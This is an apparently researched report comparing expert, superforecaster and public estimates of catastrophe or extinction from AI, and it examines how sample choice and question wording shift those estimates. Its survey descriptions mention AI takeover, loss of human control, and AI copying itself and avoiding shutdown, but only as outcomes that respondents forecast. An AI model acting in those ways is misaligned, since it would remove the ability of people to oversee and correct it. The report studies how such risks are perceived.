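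Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored best. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. People who do well at reciprocal scoring tend to make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over many decades.

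Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists. The threshold for catastrophe is the same as in LEAP, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
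| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The relative gap was largest for the near future. The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio was about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100. Ratios between such small probabilities are unstable, but the pattern suggests the groups disagreed partly about when AI would become dangerous.

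Some of the gap was unrelated to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, compared with 1 per cent for the median superforecaster. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. But the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

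Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

In both groups, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five highest-scoring AI specialists had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, below even that of the superforecasters. This is a weak reason to trust the lower figures. Five people is a very small sample, and superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, which may just mean they knew how other superforecasters think.

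Despite the superforecasters' low probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. People can think a danger is unlikely and still think it gets too little attention.

The organisers also surveyed members of the public, but the public's answers are hard to compare with the tournament's because estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages.

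### Why the forecasters and specialists disagreed

In 2022 the superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive much later than many specialists did. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 13 per cent, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. AGI here meant AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or that changed the world just as profoundly.

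A survey after the tournament tested how much this mattered. Participants had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction. Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's earlier forecasts:

| Median chance of extinction | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
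| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

The gap between the groups narrowed only a little when they assumed AGI would exist, but much more when the forecasts extended another century. The comparison is slightly uneven because the longer-range questions were about human extinction from any cause, not just AI. Still, many superforecasters appear to have accepted that powerful AI might eventually end humanity while doubting it would happen within a few decades.

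The Forecasting Research Institute examined the disagreement more closely in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and for eight weeks they read, debated and forecast together. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group consisted of specialists whom the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended. (Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them give high priority to risks from AI.)

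At the start of the project, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. By the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed, so the gap is not a measure of how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are. The project is valuable for what it found about why the participants disagreed.

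Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group an 88 per cent chance, that AI would by then outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

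Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap either. The organisers looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer to even one of the best questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

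The remaining disagreements concerned what would happen once AI was powerful:

- how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But the groups nearly agreed on the risk over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

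The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted predictions that depended on many theoretical steps. They were more willing to change their minds if someone demonstrated a dangerous ability. The concerned group began from the fact that more intelligent species, humans above all, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and events before 2030 are unlikely to disprove either.

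Superforecasters have since caught up with the experts on timing. In LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to meet than the tournament's, but the change since 2022 is still large. Superforecasters might now give a much higher figure than the tournament's 0.38 per cent.

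### A survey in which voters saw more danger

The clearest evidence against a reversal comes from Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they gave the same questionnaire to 396 registered American voters and 118 AI researchers who had published at one of three leading machine learning conferences. It described 18 possible harms from advanced AI, from loss of privacy to human extinction. For each harm, respondents used one slider to rate how likely it was within the next decade or two, from 0 to 100 per cent, and another to rate how much it would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

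The voters gave higher ratings than the researchers for both likelihood and impact. They also thought the three existential risks were more likely: extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and an AI takeover that imposes an oppressive government. This is the classic pattern, and it holds even for outcomes where AI specialists are known for their high estimates. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging. The voters rated terrorism and other misuse especially high relative to other harms.

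Both samples had weaknesses. Only 120 of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed agreed to take part, so unusually worried or unusually calm people could easily have distorted the result. The 396 voters came from an online recruitment service, and the team weighted their answers to match registered voters, but that is a small sample for weighting. Both groups answered 36 questions about risk and several others in about ten minutes, or less than 20 seconds per question. Their answers are quick impressions, whereas LEAP's experts spend far longer and have to give reasons.

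The result agrees with the German study by Brauner and colleagues, in which experts also thought it less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape control, although the two surveys covered different countries and different experts. In LEAP, experts gave a higher probability than the public did to an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. All three results could be right if the public distinguishes less sharply than experts do between a bad accident and the end of the world. Someone who gives both a moderately high probability would be below the experts on the accident and above them on the end of the world.

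### Does the public expect weaker AI?

The public may also give lower figures in LEAP because it expects AI to be less capable. The Forecasting Research Institute published relevant forecasts from the eighth survey, a month before the question about disasters. The first row of this table uses the scale of technological importance on which electricity is level 8. The software forecasts use tests by METR, which measure tasks by how long they take a human expert.

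| Average or median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's level of impact by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance of a limited disaster by 2050 (ninth survey) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

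The public expected about as much progress as the other groups by the end of 2026, but much slower progress after that. On the eight-hour tasks, the groups ranked in the same order as on disasters, with superforecasters expecting the fastest progress and the most danger, and the public the slowest progress and the least danger. The gap in expectations had also grown over nine months, as the superforecasters' average forecast for AI's impact rose by 0.39 levels and the public's by only 0.07.

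Carelessness is unlikely to explain the public's lower expectations. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress from AI than the other.

Three groups falling in the same order is weak evidence of a cause, but the experts' answers support the explanation. They thought a global catastrophe was much more likely if progress was rapid than if it was slow. If the public reasons the same way and expects progress closer to the slow scenario, it should give lower figures.

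The survey of voters fits too. Everyone who took it first read an introduction saying that advanced AI was expected to transform society and outperform humans at more and more tasks. This gave voters who would otherwise have doubted these claims less reason to do so, and the voters' estimates were higher than the researchers'. The survey did not test whether the introduction had this effect.

Expectations about capability may explain only part of the gap. In 2025 the public gave a 22 per cent chance that AI would be at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the experts gave 32 per cent, a smaller difference than the one on disasters. People may also underestimate how risks add up over time. If the chance of a limited disaster were the same every year, about 1.7 per cent a year would produce the public's 35 per cent by the end of 2050, and about 3.9 per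 cent would produce the experts' 62 per cent. Both annual figures sound small, and practised forecasters are probably more likely to do the calculation. Comparing all three groups' answers under the same scenario of AI progress would separate these explanations. If the public's figures stayed lower even when everyone assumed rapid progress, weaker expectations could not be the main reason.

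## How much does the choice of experts change the answer?

The choice of experts can change the estimated chance of catastrophe more than tenfold. The clearest evidence comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament, where several groups answered the same question about human extinction from AI by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the groups' medians, each with a margin of error:

| Group | People | Median | Margin of error (95%) |
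|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risks | about 30 | 2% | 1–4% |
| AI specialists | about 30 | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The nuclear and biological specialists had no special knowledge of AI, yet their median estimate was close to the AI specialists' and about five times the superforecasters'. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to explain little of the gap between specialists and superforecasters. The gap may instead reflect something else the specialists had in common, such as a career spent studying disasters or the way the organisers found them.

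### Who is on the list

A sampling frame is the list or pool from which a survey draws its respondents. No register of AI experts exists, so each research team makes its own list, usually from people who have published papers. The table covers the main surveys in this field, including a 2022 survey in which Michael and colleagues questioned computational linguists, who study how computers process language.

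| Survey | Sampling frame | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 738 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at five AI conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, living in the US | 1,013 | 13% |
| Bao and colleagues, 2022 | Authors of AI papers at American institutions | 2,352 | 8% |
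| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | 5% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at three machine learning conferences | 118 | 1.5% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Specialists and superforecasters | 169 | recruited panel |
| LEAP, 2025–26 | AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists | 339 | recruited panel |

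The surveys drew their experts from quite different groups. The AI Impacts surveys reached researchers who had published at highly competitive venues. O'Donovan's survey could reach anyone with a relevant paper on arXiv, including scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. Pew found its experts through conferences that included both leading research meetings and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, so some of them probably sell or manage AI systems but do no AI research.

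None of these surveys isolates AI safety specialists, who give much higher figures. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term risks from AI, the median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their developers or users intended. That outcome is broader than extinction, so the figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3 per cent. The respondents had also chosen to work on these risks, which few people would do if they thought the danger was negligible.

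Policy researchers' views are harder to determine. Pew's sampling frame included speakers at conferences on government and law, and LEAP recruited policy specialists, but the headline figures combine their answers with those of other experts. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy experts separately, but its published takeaways include no probability of an AI catastrophe.

### How non-response can distort a survey

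In every survey in the table with a response rate, fewer than one in five of the people contacted took part. This could skew the results if those who replied held different opinions from those who did not, a problem called non-response bias.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are highly concerned about catastrophe. If 20 per cent of the concerned researchers and 10 per cent of the rest reply to a survey, it gets 60 replies from the first group and 70 from the second. About 46 per cent of respondents are then highly concerned, compared with 30 per cent of the field.

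The general formula is:

share in the survey = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the true share of concerned people and *r* is how many times as likely they are to reply as everyone else. The overall response rate does not appear in the formula. If 40 per cent of the concerned researchers and 20 per cent of the others had replied, the response rate would have doubled from 13 to 26 per cent, and the survey would still have shown 46 per cent. But a very high response rate limits the error because it leaves few people out. With 900 replies from the same 1,000 researchers, the survey could not show more than 33 per cent.

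We can also use the formula to work back from a survey result to the share among all researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. If researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as others, their true share was about 23 per cent, or about 55 per cent if they were half as likely.

The median also depends on who replies. In the same survey, the median was 5 per cent because 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If these people had been twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 41 per cent and the true median would be below 5 per cent.

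Non-response can also bias surveys of the public. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 91 per cent of the invited panel members took part, but the response rate falls to 3 per cent when it includes people who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. Pew can partly correct for this because it knows the make-up of the American population and can give more weight to underrepresented groups. It had no such benchmark for AI experts and left their answers unweighted. Its margin of error for the experts, about three percentage points, accounts for chance variation but not for non-response bias.

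### What AI Impacts checked

AI Impacts tried to attract people regardless of their opinions. In a trial, it offered $50 to a random 5 per cent of its list and nothing to another 5 per cent. The people offered money were much more likely to reply, so AI Impacts then paid everyone. Payment gives people with no particular interest in a topic a reason to answer. The invitation was also vague about the subject, although it linked to AI Impacts' earlier, well-publicised surveys. Pew paid its experts too, but after a poor initial response it rewrote its invitations to emphasise the topic more, which may have attracted people with stronger views.

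Grace and colleagues then looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61 per cent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely. The paper's abstract describes most groups as responding at similar rates, which understates these differences.

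Still, correcting for these differences would probably change the results little. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median 5 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment. Senior researchers also answered much like everyone else. Among all respondents, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 59 per cent of those with at least 1,000 citations. The share was lower, at 48 per cent, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

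Respondents were also unlikely to stop at a question they disliked. On average, 96 per cent of those who saw a question about AI answered it.

The main limit of these checks is that they compare people's characteristics, not their opinions. In the worked example, the concerned researchers could have had the same mix of sexes, employers and citation counts as the others. The survey would then have passed the demographic check but still shown 46 per cent instead of 30.

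A stronger test would be to offer a random sample of non-respondents a much larger payment to answer one question about catastrophe. If most of them accepted and gave the same answers as the original respondents, non-response bias would be a much smaller worry.

### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors to take their survey and offered no payment. Of those invited, 7.6 per cent started the survey, which is the response rate they give, and 5.3 per cent finished it. The analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the people invited.

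The team assumes some self-selection but does not say in which direction. The survey questions covered risks, responsibilities and public involvement in AI, so they probably appealed most to researchers who already cared about AI's effects on society. If so, the results may overstate how much researchers in the field worry about harms such as misuse and false information.

The effect on worry about extinction is harder to guess. People who fear extinction also care about AI's effects, but the survey's focus on other issues may have put some of them off. The finding that few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry would hold even if the bias were fairly large. The share was 3.4 per cent, and if people with this worry had been only half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 7 per cent.

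### Effective altruists in the tournament

About 42 per cent of the experts in the forecasting tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Critics argue that the organisers recruited too many experts from a community already worried about AI and that this raised the experts' estimates.

The criticism is reasonable, but the figures don't show how large the effect was. Attending a meetup does not make someone a committed member, and the 42 per cent covers all the tournament's experts, not just those on AI. Comparing the forecasts of AI specialists who had attended one with those who had not would help, but there were only about 30 such specialists, so the result would be very uncertain.

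Even a large difference between attendees and others could be explained in two ways. Some people may have joined the movement for other reasons, absorbed its concern about AI and then become specialists. Others may have studied AI first, concluded that it was dangerous and then gone to meetups to find like-minded people. In the second case, excluding attendees would remove people because of what they had learned about AI.

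In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the issue put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already worried.

The size of this difference is uncertain because the paper's other results on it conflict. One table shows that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. Another shows the same group's median for that outcome as 5 per cent. They cannot both be right, because if more than half of a group answers above 10 per cent, its median must be above 10 per cent too.

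Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters moved little towards the specialists' views during the tournament, which suggests that learning about the arguments is not enough to cause concern. But the superforecasters may have joined with settled opinions, and four months of part-time debate is a poor substitute for years of work in a field.

### Company researchers and academics

Most of the surveys include AI company staff, but usually under a broad heading such as "industry", which also covers start-ups and ordinary software firms. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, looked more closely at the companies that build the most capable systems. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025: seven researchers at these companies, four who had left them, nine academics, three people elsewhere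 in industry and two at non-profit organisations.

The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. In a scenario called an intelligence explosion, these systems design better systems, which design better ones in turn, faster each time and eventually without human help. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

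The company researchers took explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. All the researchers at the leading companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work. Some academics had hardly considered it, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever thought about it.

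These interviews cannot show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14 per cent took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal connections and other participants' recommendations. Nearly all of these routes favour people already interested in the subject. One researcher developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and an AI model sorted participants into some of them, but no second person independently checked the results.

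The contrast between companies and academia seems to conflict with the AI Impacts survey, where both sectors gave a median of 5 per cent. This may be partly because the leading AI companies employ only a small share of industry researchers, whose views could differ sharply from those of other researchers without changing the median. The questions also differed. A person can expect AI to improve very quickly and still think that humans will probably keep control of it.

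Elsewhere in industry, researchers seem less worried than academics. In O'Donovan's survey, researchers at companies were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The researchers in an industry sample could seem calm or alarmed, depending on how many work at the companies building the most advanced systems.

### Gender, region and belief in AGI

Men and women among Pew Research Center's experts had very different general opinions of AI:

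| Opinion | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 81% | 64% |

The gender mix of an expert sample can shift a survey's results on general opinion by a few percentage points. Women made up about a tenth of the AI Impacts samples and 18 per cent of O'Donovan's, and Pew's percentages imply that they made up about a quarter of its sample. If only a tenth of Pew's experts had been women, about 60 per cent of the whole sample would have expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, instead of 56 per cent.

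In the AI Impacts survey, women expected less extreme results from advanced AI than men did, both good and bad. In O'Donovan's survey, 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men named bias as their greatest worry.

AI Impacts respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, twice the figure for those educated in Europe or North America. A survey that reached fewer researchers educated in Asia could therefore produce a lower estimate.

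Belief that AGI is inevitable was more strongly associated with worry about catastrophe. In O'Donovan's survey, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who agreed named existential risk or the difficulty of aligning AI with human values as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 10 per cent of those who disagreed and 2 per cent of those who agreed.

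The believers in AGI were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This can fit with their greater fear of extinction, since only a small minority of them named catastrophe as their main worry. So a sample with many believers could show both more fear of extinction and more support for rapid development.

### Would the gap with the public survive matching?

Some of the differences between experts and the public must come from the experts' demographics rather than their knowledge of AI. Among the researchers in O'Donovan's survey, 81 per cent were men and 71 per cent had a doctorate, both far higher shares than in the general population.

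Balancing the number of men and women among Pew's experts closes little of the gap in optimism, and adjusting the public sample closes even less. Among the public, 12 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If the public sample had contained the same share of men as the expert sample, its overall figure would have risen by about two points, and the gap would have shrunk from 39 points to 37.

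Neither Pew nor O'Donovan's team matched experts with the public on education or income. A better comparison group would be well-paid professionals with advanced degrees in subjects unrelated to AI. If they were as optimistic as AI experts, expertise in AI would explain little of the gap.

Matching could also widen the gap on questions where experts see more risk than the public. Women in Pew's public sample were less positive about AI than men, so a public sample with more men would probably look less worried. This would narrow the gap on questions where the public is more worried than experts. But experts gave the higher probability on LEAP's question about a limited disaster, so including more men would widen that gap if women in the public also think disasters are more likely than men do. That is uncertain, since women in the AI Impacts survey gave lower probabilities to extreme outcomes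 than men did.

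## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Wording can change an estimate far more than the choice of experts does. In an experiment linked to the 2022 forecasting tournament, a new form of question lowered the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Most wording effects are much smaller, but many could still create or hide a gap between experts and the public.

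### Percentages and odds

A survey can ask for an answer as a percentage, odds, a choice of phrases or free text. Researchers call this the elicitation format. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, tried two formats on a public sample of 912 college graduates.

When people were asked for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction, and their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

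A drop from 5 per cent (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million is a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 per cent (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

This is enough to reverse a comparison between groups. The public's 2 per cent for AI was about five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, but 1 in 30 million is more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' figure. (The second comparison is unfair, since the superforecasters answered only in percentages.)

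The follow-up survey introduced the odds and the examples together, so the experiment does not show that odds alone lower people's estimates. Odds might lower estimates because people mostly see them used for rare events, such as winning a lottery. The examples might also lower estimates, because a 1 in 20 chance of extinction looks enormous next to a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning. Separating the two effects would take four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without examples. A fifth group could see only examples of common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

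There is some independent evidence that expressing a risk as odds changes how people perceive it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20 people" as a greater risk than "5 per cent". Someone who wants to express a small risk might therefore give a lower probability when answering in odds. That fits the direction of the result but does not come close to explaining its size. Perhaps many respondents had no particular number in mind and based their answers on whatever the survey showed them.

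Experts may be less easily swayed by the wording. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results, an employee suggested that most of the specialists already had considered views and that superforecasters were more used to probabilities. The tournament forecasts support this to some extent, because answering in percentages evidently did not stop the superforecasters from giving tiny numbers. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001 per cent. But even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

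The employee also said the Institute had started a project on forecasting low probabilities. In October 2025, Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, still knew of only one study that had observed the effect.

### Could 5 per cent mean something much smaller?

If the format effect applies to AI researchers, those who told AI Impacts "5 per cent" might have meant a far lower probability. Grace thinks this is unlikely. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels they should enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10 per cent or more, and it would be strange if many of those answers were sincere but hardly any of the answers around 5 were. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had probably compared it with other rare risks, yet their answers were similar to or somewhat higher than other respondents'.

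The first argument holds only if people begin with a tiny number and round it. Some may instead begin with a feeling, such as "very unlikely but possible", and look for a percentage that matches it. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 looks suitably small. The argument about researchers who had thought more is better evidence, although worry may have led them to think more in the first place.

Some changes in question format affect AI researchers' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, which asked in two ways when AI would reach a milestone. Some respondents gave the year by which it had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The answers should have been consistent, since both formats ask about the same underlying forecast, but they differed on every prediction in the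 survey. The survey team averaged the results, which is reasonable but does not show which format came closer to what people believed.

### One greatest worry

The form of the question also explains an apparent contradiction between the two largest surveys of AI researchers. In AI Impacts' survey, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent. When O’Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4 per cent of the responses named existential risk. Both results can be true of the same people, as this invented group of five shows:

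| Researcher | Greatest worry | Chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A | False information | 5% |
| B | Malicious use | 10% |
| C | Job losses | 5% |
| D | Bias | 1% |
| E | Privacy | 2% |

The median estimate of the probability of extinction is 5 per cent, and nobody names extinction as their greatest worry. But someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could still name it, because it would be so much worse than their other worries.

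The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 responses and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. With so many categories, every worry looks rare. Malicious use, the most common, had only 10.6 per cent, and the average category had a little under 3 per cent.

Several other categories are closely related to existential risk. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 4.0 per cent of responses concerned alignment and control, 2.0 per cent advanced AI and 1.0 per cent the disempowerment of humans. With existential risk, the total is 10.4 per cent, though the true share is lower if some responses were in more than one category. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also found that people who wrote about misuse seldom described a specific case, so some may have been thinking of fraud and others of engineered diseases.

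O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They argue that asking researchers for predictions treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Grace answers that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, so it is useful to know what relatively well-informed people guess. A government that wants to know which harms researchers would like it to address first would learn more from the open question, but it would learn almost nothing about how likely they think a catastrophe is.

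### Threats that people name without a list

Open questions also change the public's answers. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose up to three causes from a list:

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
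|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the open survey named three causes, while those choosing from the list seem to have picked about two on average, so the percentages in the first column should be higher. They are higher for climate change, pandemics and asteroids, but lower for nuclear weapons, at least partly because people who wrote only "war" were put in another category.

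Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons why people might choose AI from a list of concerns but not name it in an open question. They may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when they see it listed. Or they may think of it but worry that it sounds silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list makes it feel like a respectable answer. The first explanation would mean that lists partly create the concern they measure, while the second would mean that open questions miss some of it.

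Neither column gives a probability. Someone who lists AI third may think it has a tiny chance of causing extinction, while someone who leaves it out may put the chance at 10 per cent but consider three other threats more likely. We also can't compare the 9 per cent with O'Donovan's 3.4 per cent, because one question was about causes of extinction and the other about worries over AI.

### Which outcome, and by when

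Surveys that report a risk of "catastrophe" often mean very different events. These are the outcomes and periods in the main surveys:

| Survey | Outcome | Period | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, limited disaster | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Percentage |
| Saeri and colleagues | Any of several thresholds, including over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Five years, to late 2030 | Probability spread over five levels of harm |
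| LEAP and the 2022 tournament, catastrophe | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Percentage |
| 2022 tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Percentage |
| AI Impacts, main question | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Percentage |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Extinction, collapse of civilisation and oppressive AI takeover, rated separately | Next decade or two | Slider from 0 to 100% |
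| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Extinction | By 2100 | Percentage |
| YouGov's repeated question | The end of the human race on Earth | No limit | Level of concern |
| Public First for Politico | The destruction of humanity | "Eventually" | Level of risk |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold for deaths is over 800 times as high as Saeri's. An AI-designed disease that killed two million people would count as a catastrophe in Saeri's study but not in the tournament. If AI permanently took control of the world without killing anyone, AI Impacts' main question would cover it, but the tournament's questions would not.

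AI Impacts tested smaller changes by giving random groups of researchers one of three versions of its question. These are the results for 2023:

| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | No limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

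The second result is hard to reconcile with the first. Any extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the first kind cannot be more likely than the second. Yet the median estimate for extinction from loss of control was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the difference in means is too large to attribute to chance.

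Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. The wording is also ambiguous. Some researchers may have read it as "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", and a higher answer to that question would be logical.

The median doubled, which makes the effect of the wording look larger than it was. Depending on the wording, 41 to 51 per cent of researchers gave an answer of at least 10 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so when that share passes half, the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent.

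When the question added a limit of 100 years, the mean was only 1.8 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps most researchers expect any such AI disaster to happen within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the date. In the tournament, where each person made forecasts for several dates, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was thousands of times higher for 2100 than for 2030. People probably pay more attention to a deadline when they can see another one beside it.

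### Why "somewhat likely" is not a probability

Polls of the public often offer phrases instead of numbers as answers. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, for example, 44 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. Nobody knows what probability they meant by "somewhat likely", so the result doesn't show that nearly half the country expected extinction.

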